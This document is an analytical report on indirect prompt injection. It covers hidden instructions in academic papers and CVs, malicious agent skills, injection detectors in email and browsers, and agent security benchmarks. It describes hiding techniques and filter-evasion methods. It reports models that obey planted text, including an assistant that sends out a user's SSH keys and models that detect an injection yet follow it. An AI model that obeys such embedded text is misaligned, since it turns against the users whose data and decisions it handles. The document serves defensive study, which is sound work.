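The newspaper Nikkei Asia first reported the practice on July 1. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, its reporters found 17 papers with hidden messages on arXiv, a server where researchers post manuscripts before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Ten days later, the journal Nature reported that it had independently found 18, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries. The two sets may overlap, so the totals can't be added.

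Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 and sorted them by what they asked for:

| Request to the AI reviewer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Write a positive review | 10 |
| Recommend acceptance | 3 |
| Both of these | 2 |
| Follow a detailed outline, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention | 3 |

Lin searched for phrases from prompts that were already known, so the count has the same weakness as the web scans. The same searches found no cases on four other preprint servers or in published papers. The statistician Andrew Gelman used a similar search and found several papers. Wu (2025) reported for the Washington Post, in *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*, that Gelman worried other authors had hidden the evidence better.

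### Why the papers passed arXiv's checks

arXiv does screen papers before they appear. Volunteer experts check that each one is a genuine piece of scholarship in the right subject category, which is a different job from looking for text that nobody can see.

Some of the formatting rules might have helped. *Policies for Format Requirements* requires type between 10 and 14 points, which rules out a prompt in microscopic lettering, but nothing on the list forbids white text at 10 points. The list also requires papers to be machine-readable, which helps with search and indexing but lets a chatbot read the hidden line.

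A commenter on the blog post *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (2025) wondered how the hidden prompts got through plagiarism checks. Plagiarism software looks for overlap with earlier work, and one short sentence adds almost nothing to the overlap in a paper of several thousand words, even if ten other papers contain it.

Some authors withdrew their papers from conferences or asked arXiv to take them down. Others posted clean versions, but the earlier versions stayed public because arXiv treats announced papers as a permanent record. The Stevens Institute of Technology opened a review of a paper by one of its faculty. A co-author of two other papers told Gelman that a colleague had added the prompts without asking.

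arXiv has since become stricter about AI, though mainly about a different problem. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors risk a year's suspension for submitting unchecked output from a language model. arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about any it misses. The examples of evidence are invented references and remarks that the model left in the text. A program that looks for those leftover remarks could presumably look for orders to an AI reviewer too.

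### What the conferences did

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned that authors were hiding prompts in papers after it had chosen its papers for 2025. Its organisers then searched the submissions and found a handful of hidden prompts among the accepted papers. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls a hidden prompt scientific misconduct if its purpose is to obtain a favourable review. ICML doesn't accept the excuse that its reviewers were forbidden to use language models, just as an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though reviewers aren't allowed to take one.

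The organisers didn't reject the papers they had found, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. They reported the authors to the conference's board instead.

The penalty for 2026 was much harsher. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, warned that one paper with an injected prompt could lead ICML to reject every paper by any of its authors. A senior researcher who co-wrote a dozen submissions could have them all rejected because a student hid a prompt in one of them, so they have good reason to check the files before submission.

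The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large conference, has a narrower rule. It treats a hidden prompt as collusion if the prompt leads a language model to write a positive review. By that wording, an author whose prompt failed would not have colluded.

Philosophy News quotes an author who says a conference rejected their paper before peer review because it contained a hidden prompt. The account doesn't name the conference, but the author concluded that the organisers must scan for such prompts. This is only one person's inference, though the timing fits a screen that caught the text before reviewers read it.

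Software screening can need a lot of human work. By its own account, ICLR (2026) checked the references in that year's submissions against bibliographic databases and the web to find citations of papers that didn't exist. The software often flagged genuine references, for example when an author had translated a foreign title into English, so ICLR rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it. Hidden instructions to an AI reviewer should be easier to verify, because a person who sees the text can usually tell what it is for.

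### Whether the prompts changed reviews

Lin cites an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which injected text raised a paper's average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, the prompts found on arXiv had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for a negative or critical review. A reviewer who just asks for a review is therefore probably an easier target than one who asks the model to find the paper's weaknesses.

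ICML provided better evidence from actual peer review in 2026, when it hid instructions of its own. Some authors caught with hidden prompts had said they only wanted to expose reviewers who used AI. Lin rejects this defense because their prompts asked for praise, which would benefit them, while a real trap would ask for something neutral or absurd.

ICML's organisers used a neutral prompt injection to detect reviews written with language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers chose two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, then added a hidden instruction to the PDF for any language model to include both in its review. An honest reviewer would almost never use both phrases by chance. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person also checked every match.

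In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. During the review itself, it identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML rejected 497 papers as a result. It was punishing reviewers for using AI on other people's papers, not authors for hiding prompts in their own.

The 795 reviews show that hidden text in an ordinary PDF can change what commercial models write for real users who don't know it is there. The true number of AI-written reviews was probably higher. Agarwal and colleagues note that the trap was publicly known for most of the review period and easy to avoid, so it mostly caught people who pasted in the model's answer unchanged.

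But the success of a harmless request doesn't prove that a dishonest one would work as well. Including two odd phrases in a review doesn't conflict with what the reviewer asked for, but praising a weak paper does.

### Reviewers who saw the trap

NeurIPS, a third large AI conference, planted hidden prompts of the same kind in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, was reviewing eight of its papers and converted some of the PDFs into Word documents, which made the prompts visible. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Auer assumed the authors had tried to cheat and initially rejected the first paper, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden prompts in a second one. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing.

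Auer's mistake was an unusual false positive. The text was hidden and contained instructions for an AI, so an injection detector would have been right to flag it, but the authors hadn't written it. A reviewer's scanner would flag every paper from a conference that adds such text. Organisers who also want to scan for injections have to check the authors' files before adding their own text.

### Finding hidden text in a manuscript

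Character recognition suits manuscripts better than most material, because the file has a fixed appearance. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-written peer reviews, describes an earlier method that compares the text recognised on each page with the text stored in the PDF and passes any mismatch to an injection detector. The method depends on accurate character recognition, and running it on every submission can be expensive. ICLR's 19,525 submissions in 2026 would come to about 290,000 pages if they averaged 15 pages each.

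*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) lists newer ways to hide an instruction. One uses a font whose letters look different from the characters stored in the file. Comparing the page with the stored text should still catch this. Another keeps the instruction in an external resource, where scanning only the manuscript wouldn't find it.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without giving it any instruction. In one study cited in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised their AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. Injection detectors won't catch this because it isn't prompt injection, and a screen couldn't reasonably forbid it because authors are supposed to make their papers read well.

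### CVs

Job applicants were hiding text in CVs before employers used language models. Early screening software counted keywords, so some applicants added lists of skills in white text. David C's example is a newer version of this trick, in which the hidden text is an instruction to the AI.

An application system can accidentally expose a hidden line when it extracts a CV's text, because plain text has no color or size. A recruiter who reads the extracted version may see the line, as Auer did after converting the PDF, but one who looks only at the original layout and the model's score will not.

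A check for hidden text in CVs would flag hidden keyword lists, an older trick, as well as prompt injections. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 CVs contain hidden text and 5 of those contain an instruction to an AI. If the check flags exactly those 50, its precision for prompt injection is only 10%. The employer may not mind, because it has reason to distrust applicants who hide either keywords or instructions. But some of the 50 may be innocent, such as an applicant whose template had leftover text behind a picture.

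An injected prompt can also be on a web page that the CV links to. Unit 42 found a personal website with invisible text instructing AI systems to rate its owner as extremely qualified. A hiring tool that followed a link to the site from an application would read that text, even if the CV itself contained nothing unusual. Unit 42 doesn't report that any employer's system followed the instruction, and describes the "hire me" prompts seen in CVs so far as low-impact or anecdotal.

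An employer could remove much of the risk by giving the model only the text that character recognition finds on the page. This would not stop instructions in visible text, but a person who opened the CV could notice them.

### Skills and other add-ons for agents

A skill is a package that an AI agent uses to do a particular task. It usually contains a file of instructions in plain language, sometimes with scripts for the agent to run. The purchasing manager might install one for comparing suppliers' quotes.

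Malware scanning was designed for code. It can catch a skill with a script that steals saved passwords, or one that sends the agent to a known malicious download.

Suppose the quote-comparison skill contains no scripts, but one line tells the agent to email a copy of each quote to an outside address, supposedly for currency conversion. A malware scanner would find no harmful code. An ordinary sandbox would reveal nothing either, as with the attached price list. A sandbox with a working agent and a dummy mailbox could reveal the theft if the testers gave the agent a quote to compare.

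An injection detector has a different problem, because every honest skill consists of instructions to an AI. The quote-comparison skill is a borderline case of prompt injection, since the agent is meant to treat a skill as instructions, not data. It is more like a malicious program written in English.

A more promising check compares what a skill does with what it is supposed to do. Comparing quotes shouldn't require sending email, so a language model reviewing the package might flag that line. But the currency conversion provides a plausible reason for the email, and the package could also contain text aimed at the reviewing model, like the scam advert. Permissions are more dependable. If the store makes each skill declare the tools it needs and the agent enforces the list, a skill without permission to send mail can't email the quotes anywhere, however its instructions are worded.

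Approval also applies only to the version the store examined. The developer can add the harmful line in a later update, so the store has to scan each update as well. If a skill tells the agent to fetch its instructions from a website, those instructions can change without an update. Agents can also install skills from outside any store, as the Moltbook post mentioned earlier invited them to do.

### Who found the payloads

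In most of the known cases, people outside the screening process found the text, after it was already public:

| Payload | Who found it | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scam advert page | Outside investigators at Unit 42 | Already online |
| Papers on arXiv | Reporters and academics, often by searching for phrases | Already public, in one case since December 2024 |
| Papers at ICML 2025 | The organisers, in a special search | After acceptance |
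| Paper in the author's account quoted by Philosophy News | Probably the conference's software | Before review |
| Prompts planted by NeurIPS | Human reviewers, one of them after converting files | During review |

This pattern arises partly because reporters and security companies can search only what is public, so they find the payloads that a screen let through or that never faced one. Organisations usually don't report the payloads their screening catches. ICLR rejected 779 of its 2026 submissions for breaking rules on procedure or content, but it didn't say how many of those rejections were for hidden prompts, and the number could be zero or several dozen. If conferences, employers and app stores published how many payloads they caught before acceptance, researchers could estimate how often their screening works.

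## Injection detection added to email and content security since 2024

Injection detectors look for the payload itself, which the screening of papers and adverts does not do. The early ones, from 2024, worked inside AI applications and checked text just before a model read it. Newer ones work in the email gateway and could stop the supplier's email before it reaches the purchasing manager's mailbox.

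### From AI applications to the email gateway

In 2024, Microsoft launched Prompt Shields, a service for developers of AI applications. An assistant that has retrieved the supplier's email can send the text to Prompt Shields to check it for an attack. The developer decides what the assistant does if the service detects one. By July 2025, Microsoft had connected Prompt Shields to Defender for Cloud, which lets a company monitor detections across its AI applications.

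Microsoft uses Prompt Shields as one of several layers of defense. Another, Spotlighting, marks outside text so the model can more easily tell it from instructions. Microsoft also limits what a successful attack can do, for example by asking the user to consent to some actions. These layers matter because classifiers miss some attacks, as one of Microsoft's did with EchoLeak in early 2025.

AI browsers need a similar check for web pages. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed browser agent that was screening the pages it read by September 2025. It used 25 phrase patterns and a classifier built on a language model. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser.

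Email vendors now check for prompt injection earlier, before a message reaches the recipient. *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?* (Robb, 2025) describes one such product from the security company Proofpoint. A slow scan would delay all mail, so Proofpoint uses models much smaller than the one behind ChatGPT. It updates them every couple of days with the last few hundred million emails it has processed.

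Proofpoint's chief AI and data officer, Daniel Rapp, pointed out that attackers can hide instructions in the plain-text version that an email can carry alongside its HTML, where a check of the HTML alone would miss them. The manager's mail program would normally display the HTML, but an assistant may read the plain text. Rapp said the two versions were completely different in some recent attacks. A gateway that compares them could notice a fourth paragraph that appears in only one.

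Those are specific statements about how the product works. Proofpoint's claim that its AI interprets a message's intent is much harder to assess, and Robb gives no recall or false positive rate for it.

Microsoft's email detector is the best documented, but other vendors also had detectors working by 2026. Sublime's product caught the invoice fraud with hidden instructions in October, and Google's Gmail connector can withhold a thread from an agent if it flags the thread as possible prompt injection.

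### Microsoft Defender for Office 365

Microsoft (2026) announced prompt injection protection for email on July 9, 2026, and began a public preview that month. It planned a general release for early September, then moved the date to early October. The feature is on by default and requires Defender for Office 365 Plan 2, which comes with Microsoft's E5 business subscription.

According to O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026), Defender examines an incoming email's subject and whole body, including the HTML, any hidden text, and earlier messages quoted in the thread. It converts encoded or disguised passages to a normal form before a classifier based on a language model assesses the text. Defender then combines the classifier's result with its existing signals about the email to reach a verdict.

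Defender reads the source as well as the display, so white text and tag characters shouldn't hide the fourth paragraph from it. It also reads quoted messages, where Gibney's team put its forged replies, but a false price in a quotation may not look like an instruction.

If Defender flags the supplier's email as containing an injection, it classifies the message as high confidence phishing and quarantines it. An administrator can see that "Prompt Injection Protection" was the reason and search for all messages with that label to find out who is being targeted. By default, Defender deletes a quarantined message after 15 days. A purchasing manager waiting for the new delivery dates might not learn in time that the email arrived.

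Microsoft says the feature identifies attacks that try to steal information, discover which tools an agent has, or reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The fourth paragraph is an attempt to steal information, so Defender should detect this kind of payload. An instruction to add a false task to a summary, as in Barracuda's invoice example, fits the description less well, but O365Reports illustrates the feature with a similar case, in which hidden text makes an assistant report an unpaid invoice as paid.

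Administrators can report false positives to Microsoft and make exceptions with an allow list. An exception for a security newsletter that quotes payloads would be fairly safe, but one for the packaging supplier would carry the same risk as any other override for a trusted sender.

In its July 9 notice, Microsoft says that the feature "detects and blocks" malicious injection content. In its monthly product news, Microsoft (2026) makes the slightly weaker and more defensible claim that the feature reduces the risk of such attacks reaching the inbox. Neither announcement gives the share of attacks that Defender catches.

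### Almost 10,000 detections in four weeks

The first figure for real email came in November. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft*, reported that the company said Defender had caught almost 10,000 prompt injection attempts by email in four weeks. That is about 350 a day across all the customers the feature covers.

This is a tiny number by the standards of email security. Microsoft counted 8.3 billion phishing threats in the first quarter of 2026, an average of about 2.6 billion every four weeks, or roughly 250,000 for each detected injection. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different periods and probably different sets of customers.

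The count can't show how common the attack is without an estimate of recall, the share of injected emails that Defender catches. There were about 11,000 injected emails in those four weeks if recall is 90%, but about 200,000 if it is 5%, in which case most of them reached a mailbox.

Some of the 10,000 may also have been harmless, like the flag emojis that triggered Microsoft's tag-character signature. A detector that analyzes meaning should make fewer of these mistakes, but it might still flag a training exercise or a colleague's question about a suspicious message.

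Even if every detection had been a mistake, Defender would have wrongly quarantined only 10,000 messages. If the covered mailboxes received ten billion messages in that time (an invented figure), the false positive rate would be at most one in a million. A detector can achieve such a rate by flagging only the most obvious payloads, so a low count is compatible with low recall.

### Files, chats and shared mailboxes

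Defender's new check applies to incoming email. It doesn't make every file, Teams message or web page safe for an assistant to use, according to Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them*. An attacker who had taken over the supplier's account could move the fourth paragraph to a shared document and email the manager an ordinary link to it. The detector would then find nothing in the email, and the assistant might read the document later.

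Attachments may be another gap. O365Reports says attackers can hide instructions in them, but doesn't list attachments among the parts of a message that Defender examines for injection.

Licensing also leaves a gap. Many companies have shared mailboxes, such as one for purchase orders, and Copilot can read any that its user has permission to open. Office 365 for IT Pros therefore argues that each shared mailbox that receives external email needs a Plan 2 licence. It offers a script that searches 90 days of mail records for such mailboxes. Customers without Plan 2 can instead use the cruder rule that hides all external email from Copilot.

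A separate Defender feature checks agents that run on a user's own computer, such as coding assistants. Microsoft says it inspects the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and what the tool returns. It can then record or block an attack. The check before a tool call can detect that an agent is about to send an email thread to a stranger, whereas a gateway has to predict this from the text.

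### Phrase rules, trained classifiers and language models

Injection detectors work in three main ways, and many products combine them.

A phrase rule flags a message that contains certain words or patterns, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. It runs quickly, takes little compute, and lets an administrator see why it flagged a message. But like the web scans, it misses payloads that use none of the standard phrases. Adding "forward this thread" to the rule would catch the fourth paragraph, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary business mail. Translating a payload can also evade the rule, although many attackers don't match the payload's language to the surrounding text. In Chen and colleagues' collection of web pages, the payload shared no language with the page in 24.4% of cases, and the most common mismatch was an English payload on a page in another language.

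A trained classifier works like the spam classifiers described earlier, but its labelled examples include payloads. It can recognise a reworded payload if the wording is still close to its training examples, but it is less reliable with new kinds of attack. It may also learn the wrong difference between its examples. If most attacks in its training data come from forums and most harmless pages are news articles, it can score well by recognising forums. Harmless instructions can also trigger it, as they did with Kale and Vishwanath's probes.

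The third method is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a message contains an injection. The model may recognise the request in the fourth paragraph even if it has never seen a similar payload, but this costs more and takes longer per message. The model may also flag harmless emails and web pages, because they are full of legitimate instructions. It also has to read the payload, which might contain instructions meant for it.

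### BrowseSafe++

Chen and colleagues compared the second and third methods on real payloads. *BrowseSafe++*, published in October 2026, contains 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they include a payload. About 83% of the payloads come from live websites that the browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026, and the rest come from an earlier collection. The researchers kept each payload's wording but rewrote the page around it to remove personal information.

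Both pages in a pair have the same topic and writing style, so a detector cannot score well by recognising either. The payload also had to appear in a screenshot of the page, so looking for hidden text would not have helped much. In both respects, the test resembles comparing the supplier's email with and without its fourth paragraph.

The researchers set aside 9,175 pairs for testing and gave the pages to 16 general-purpose language models. They also tested BrowseSafe-Guard, a small classifier that they had trained on the other 29,500 pairs. These are some of the results when the detectors read each page's HTML:

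| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 20.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.03% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77% | 17.28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.41% |

Chen and colleagues report accuracy, which can be used to calculate recall. Half of the pages contain a payload, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean pages that the detector does not flag. Claude Opus 5.5 did not flag 95.97% of clean pages and had an accuracy of 88.03%, so its recall was 2 × 88.03 − 95.97, or about 80%.

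Most of the strong models found nearly all the payloads but flagged far too many clean pages. Claude Sonnet 5 missed about 1% of payloads and wrongly flagged a quarter of clean pages. Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged fewer clean pages but missed about a fifth of the payloads. Llama had a low false positive rate only because it rarely flagged anything.

Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 25% to 30% of the pages. Its false positive rate on the HTML pages it did assess was 6.53%, but this rises to 23.57% if each refusal counts as a flag. An email gateway would need a policy for such refusals, since delivering the messages could let attacks through and blocking them would lose harmless mail.

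### How the small classifier learned

BrowseSafe-Guard has only 0.8 billion parameters, so it is cheap to run. Its training used both pages in each pair. The classifier gives each page a score, f, with a higher score meaning that an injection is more likely. Training then tries to minimise two penalties. The first is the usual one for classifiers, and it grows when the page with the payload scores too low or the clean page too high. The second compares the pair:

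softplus(m − f(payload page) + f(clean page)), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z)

Here m is the gap the researchers want between the two scores. Suppose m is 2 and the classifier gives the payload page 3 and the clean page 2.5. The gap is only 0.5, so the penalty is softplus(1.5), or about 1.7. If the clean page scores −1 instead, the gap is 4 and the penalty falls to about 0.13. The two pages differ only in the payload, so the classifier can reduce this penalty only by responding to the payload.

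BrowseSafe-Guard worked well on this collection, but the comparison favors it because it was trained on tens of thousands of pages built in the same way as the test pages, while the general-purpose models had only a prompt. It also did worse on the same pages in other formats. Its false positive rate rose from 1.35% on HTML to 7.40% on Markdown, a simpler text format that many agents use. Converting a page to Markdown removes much of its code, which may have contained useful clues. An email detector trained on HTML could have similar trouble with plain text.

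### Why the recall figures are probably too high

A payload could enter the collection only if the browser agent's classifier or one of its phrase patterns had first flagged the page. Three language models then examined each flagged page twice, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of the six votes were for an injection. One of the three, GPT-5.5, was also one of the models tested.

This procedure removes many harmless pages, but also the payloads that are hardest to recognise. A recall of 98% therefore means that the detector caught 98% of the payloads that other detectors could find. The problem is worse in web scans that search for known phrases.

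Attackers can also rewrite a payload that fails. Chen and colleagues built an automated attacker that tried each payload on an agent, examined why it had failed, and rewrote it. Payloads that had originally succeeded on only a few percent of tasks reached success rates of up to 95.41%, with an average of 78.79% across the agents. These figures measure how often agents obeyed, not how many of the rewritten payloads a detector would miss. But an attacker with access to a commercial filter could use the same method against it.

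Some models correctly flagged an injection when the researchers asked them to look for one, but followed the same injection while doing a task. A company therefore can't assume that an assistant is safe because its model detects injections well. This is also a reason to run a separate check on content before the assistant reads it.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Half of the pages in *BrowseSafe++* contain a payload, but almost no real emails do. This difference has a huge effect on precision.

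Suppose a billion messages include 1,000 payloads, and a detector has 90% recall and one false alarm per 10,000 harmless messages. This false positive rate is over a hundred times lower than BrowseSafe-Guard's best result. The detector finds 900 payloads but also flags about 100,000 harmless messages, so only 900 of about 100,900 flagged messages contain payloads, a precision of 0.9%.

The odds calculation used for the spam filter gives the same answer. A payload is 9,000 times as likely as a harmless message to set off the detector (0.9 divided by 0.0001). Before the detector runs, the odds that a message contains a payload are about one to a million. Multiplying those odds by 9,000 gives 0.009 to 1, so a flagged message has about a 0.9% chance of containing a payload.

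For half of the flagged messages to be real attacks, the detector could make only 900 false alarms in a billion messages, or about one in 1.1 million:

| False alarms | Harmless messages flagged | Payloads found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 250,000 | 4,000 | 900 | 18% |
| 1 in 1.1 million | 900 | 900 | 50% |

The middle row uses Microsoft's limit for its spam filter. A detector within that limit would be excellent by the standards of *BrowseSafe++*, but more than 80% of its alarms would still be false.

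After removing duplicates from the browser agent's records, Chen and colleagues had 1,092,957 real web pages that the agent's classifier or phrase patterns had flagged. The three models voted to confirm injections in only 58,036 of them, or 5.3%. The classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages before the researchers removed duplicates. Even if these included every page with a confirmed injection, only about one in ten contained an injection. The researchers wanted to gather every page that might contain an injection, so their screening may have been broader than one a company would use to block pages.

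Low precision matters more if an analyst has to read every flagged message than if the system quarantines them automatically. An analyst team could not manage 100,000 false alarms for 900 attacks. With automatic quarantine and one false alarm per 10,000 emails, a manager who receives 100 emails a day would have a harmless one quarantined about every hundred days. Many companies would find that annoying but tolerable, at least if someone could restore an important message quickly.

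### Combining detectors and other evidence

A gateway can improve precision by screening every message with a detector that uses little compute and sending only the flagged ones to a more accurate detector. If the 100,900 flagged messages went to a language model with the error rates of Claude Opus 5.5 in the table above, it would confirm 720 of the 900 payloads and wrongly confirm about 4,000 of the harmless messages. Precision would rise from 0.9% to about 15%, but overall recall would fall from 90% to 72%.

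That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. A harmless email that looks enough like an attack to fool the first detector is more likely than most to fool the second.

Evidence about the sender can also help, and Defender uses it. If payloads were 20 times as likely as harmless messages to come from a sender with no history (an invented ratio), the odds that a flagged message from such a sender contains a payload would rise from 0.009:1 to 0.18:1, a probability of about 15%.

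The same evidence helps the attacker if the message comes from the supplier's own mailbox. If a long correspondence with the customer has a ratio of 0.1, the odds fall to 0.0009 to 1, or less than one chance in a thousand. A filter that weighs all the evidence would probably deliver the email, even if the detector correctly flagged the fourth paragraph. To quarantine it, the filter would have to treat the text as decisive regardless of the sender, which would cause more false alarms in mail from trusted partners.

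### Payloads aimed at the filter

A language model that checks email can itself be the target of an injection, as it was in most of the cases Sublime was seeing in June 2026. If the model follows an instruction to answer "safe", the gateway may deliver the message.

Such attempts make sense for phishers, who already have a scam that works on people and only need to get it past the filter. But there is much more evidence of what attackers try than of how often they succeed.

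*FlipJev*, an October 2026 paper, suggests that simple attempts usually fail. Common injections flipped no decisions in 10,240 paired tests. If the tests were independent, the true success rate for such injections is probably below 0.03%. The result is less informative about a payload that someone has rewritten many times against one particular filter, as Chen and colleagues' automated attacker did with agents.

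Small classifiers don't follow instructions, so an email can't simply order them to answer "safe". They can still give low scores to attacks that use unfamiliar or carefully chosen wording. Using a classifier alongside a language model makes attacks harder, because text that gets past the language model won't necessarily get past the classifier. Link and sender checks also work regardless of what the email tells the model.

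A detector can also treat an instruction to the filter as strong evidence of an attack, because a legitimate supplier has no reason to tell a security tool that a message is safe. The attacker in the supplier example would do better to leave the instruction out and rely on the fourth paragraph looking like ordinary business.

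## What filters cost an attacker, and how agent tests should count them

The supplier's email does harm only if it reaches the mailbox, the assistant reads it, and the assistant follows the fourth paragraph. The chance of all three is a product:

P(success) = P(delivered) × P(read | delivered) × P(followed | read)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the chance that the assistant reads an email that has already arrived.

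A filter lowers the first term. Suppose the assistant reads half of the delivered emails and follows the payload in 40% of those it reads (invented figures):

| Payloads the filter stops | P(delivered) | P(success) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% |
| 9% | 91% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.2% |

The 9% row matches the best of the four open classifiers that Wu and colleagues tested. The 99% row is roughly what Defender's other layers achieved against the bulk loan campaign, which is weak evidence of how well they would catch a single inconspicuous email.

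By this formula, a filter that stops half of all payloads helps as much as a model that follows half as many. This is true only if the payloads that get through are as effective as those the filter stops, and results from one large contest suggest that they are less effective.

### What agent tests assume about delivery

Most tests of agents measure only the last term. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that most evaluations assume the malicious text is already in the model's context.

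*AgentDojo*, a widely used test, works this way. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 97 tasks for an agent, such as managing email or paying bills, and combined them with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. For each task they listed the tool calls that a correct solution needs and put the payload in the data those calls return, so an agent that does the task correctly will read it. The payload sits inside realistic content, such as the body of an email (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases, which is close to P(followed | read) for that attack.

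AgentDojo can include a filter at a later stage, after a tool returns its output. When Debenedetti and colleagues added an injection detector to check each output, attacks succeeded in only about 8% of cases, but the detector raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks.

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) criticise tests that give the attacker too much power, such as control of a whole web page. Their attacker can only open issues or write posts and comments, on private copies of GitLab (a code-hosting site) and a forum like Reddit. But the setup has no moderation step, and each test starts by sending the agent to the page that holds the payload, so the payload is still certain to be delivered and read.

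In WASP, agents started following the payload in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and setup, but achieved the attacker's goal in 0% to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". The agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so a current agent that started on an attacker's task would be more likely to finish it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a third test, a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attacker got a fixed slot in an email, file or web page that the agent was about to process. Attackers could read the agent's conversation with its user beforehand and knew which action they had to cause. They also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for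 Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues say that real attackers usually know less, and that their results don't estimate how often attacks happen outside the contest.

### Whether the agent reads the payload

The second term can vary as much as the first. An assistant with access to thousands of emails usually searches for the few most relevant to a question. When Chang and colleagues added payloads to 11 standard document collections and asked natural questions, ordinary payloads never appeared in the search results.

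They then optimised the text to rank highly, and it appeared nearly every time. In one experiment, a single such email led a GPT-4o system to send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, in over 80% of trials. P(read | delivered) was therefore close to 0 for a careless attacker and close to 1 for a skilled one.

The attacker in the supplier example doesn't need that skill. The manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail, so the assistant reads every new message.

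### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* covers more of the attack path than most tests. Microsoft researchers ran it as a public contest in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Its 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails, each meant to make an assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for.

In the first two of the contest's four levels, the user asked for a summary of recent mail, which always included the attacker's email. In the other two, the user asked about a particular topic, so the attacker's email had to rank among the ten most relevant. In the last level, the attacker also had to steal a profit forecast from another email.

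The organisers protected the assistant with Prompt Shields, Spotlighting, a language model judge, or TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal state for signs that outside text has changed its task. Some versions of each level used all four defences together. The assistant ran on Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024.

These were the results of the first phase:

| Stage | Submissions | Share of the previous stage |
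|---|---|---|
| Sent | 371,000 | |
| Retrieved for the assistant | 362,000 | 98% |
| Not flagged by a detector | 180,000 | 50% |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Correct address | 6,100 | 85% |
| Correct content | 3,000 | 49% |

About 0.8% of submissions to the contest succeeded. When the organisers replayed attacks from the contest on GPT-4o and counted unauthorised tool calls, the rate was 58%. The replay left out most of the obstacles that the original submissions faced.

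About 19% of the emails that detectors flagged made the assistant call the tool, against 4% of those they missed. Across both groups, the tool-call rate was about 11%, and half of the emails escaped detection. Multiplying those two figures predicts that 5.6% of emails would both escape detection and trigger the tool call, but only 2% did. Multiplying a success rate from one test by a filter's pass rate from another could cause the same overestimate.

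The true gap is probably smaller. Some participants sent harmless emails to probe the detectors, and submissions against Spotlighting alone always counted as undetected because it doesn't flag anything.

Teams made up for much of the low success rate by trying repeatedly. On the last level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat Prompt Shields, 32% beat the judge, and 17% beat all the defenses together. Across the levels, successful teams failed an average of 89 times before beating Prompt Shields and 506 times before beating the judge, though these numbers varied enormously between teams.

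For the second phase, the organisers improved the defenses and blocked first-phase attacks along with close paraphrases of them. Nobody then beat the full set of defenses on GPT-4o-mini. But several of the contest's detectors, run together on 1,000 ordinary Enron emails, flagged 10% of them. At that rate, a manager who receives 100 emails a day would lose ten.

The contest organisers bypassed the mail gateway and put each email directly into a simulated mailbox, so nothing checked the sender's reputation, the email's authentication or its links. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and after each one the website showed which stages the email had passed. A real attacker usually gets no feedback and may lose the sending account. On the other hand, participants couldn't see the assistant's reply and didn't know the exact name of its email tool.

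### Three hundred attempts

Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting past a filter. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

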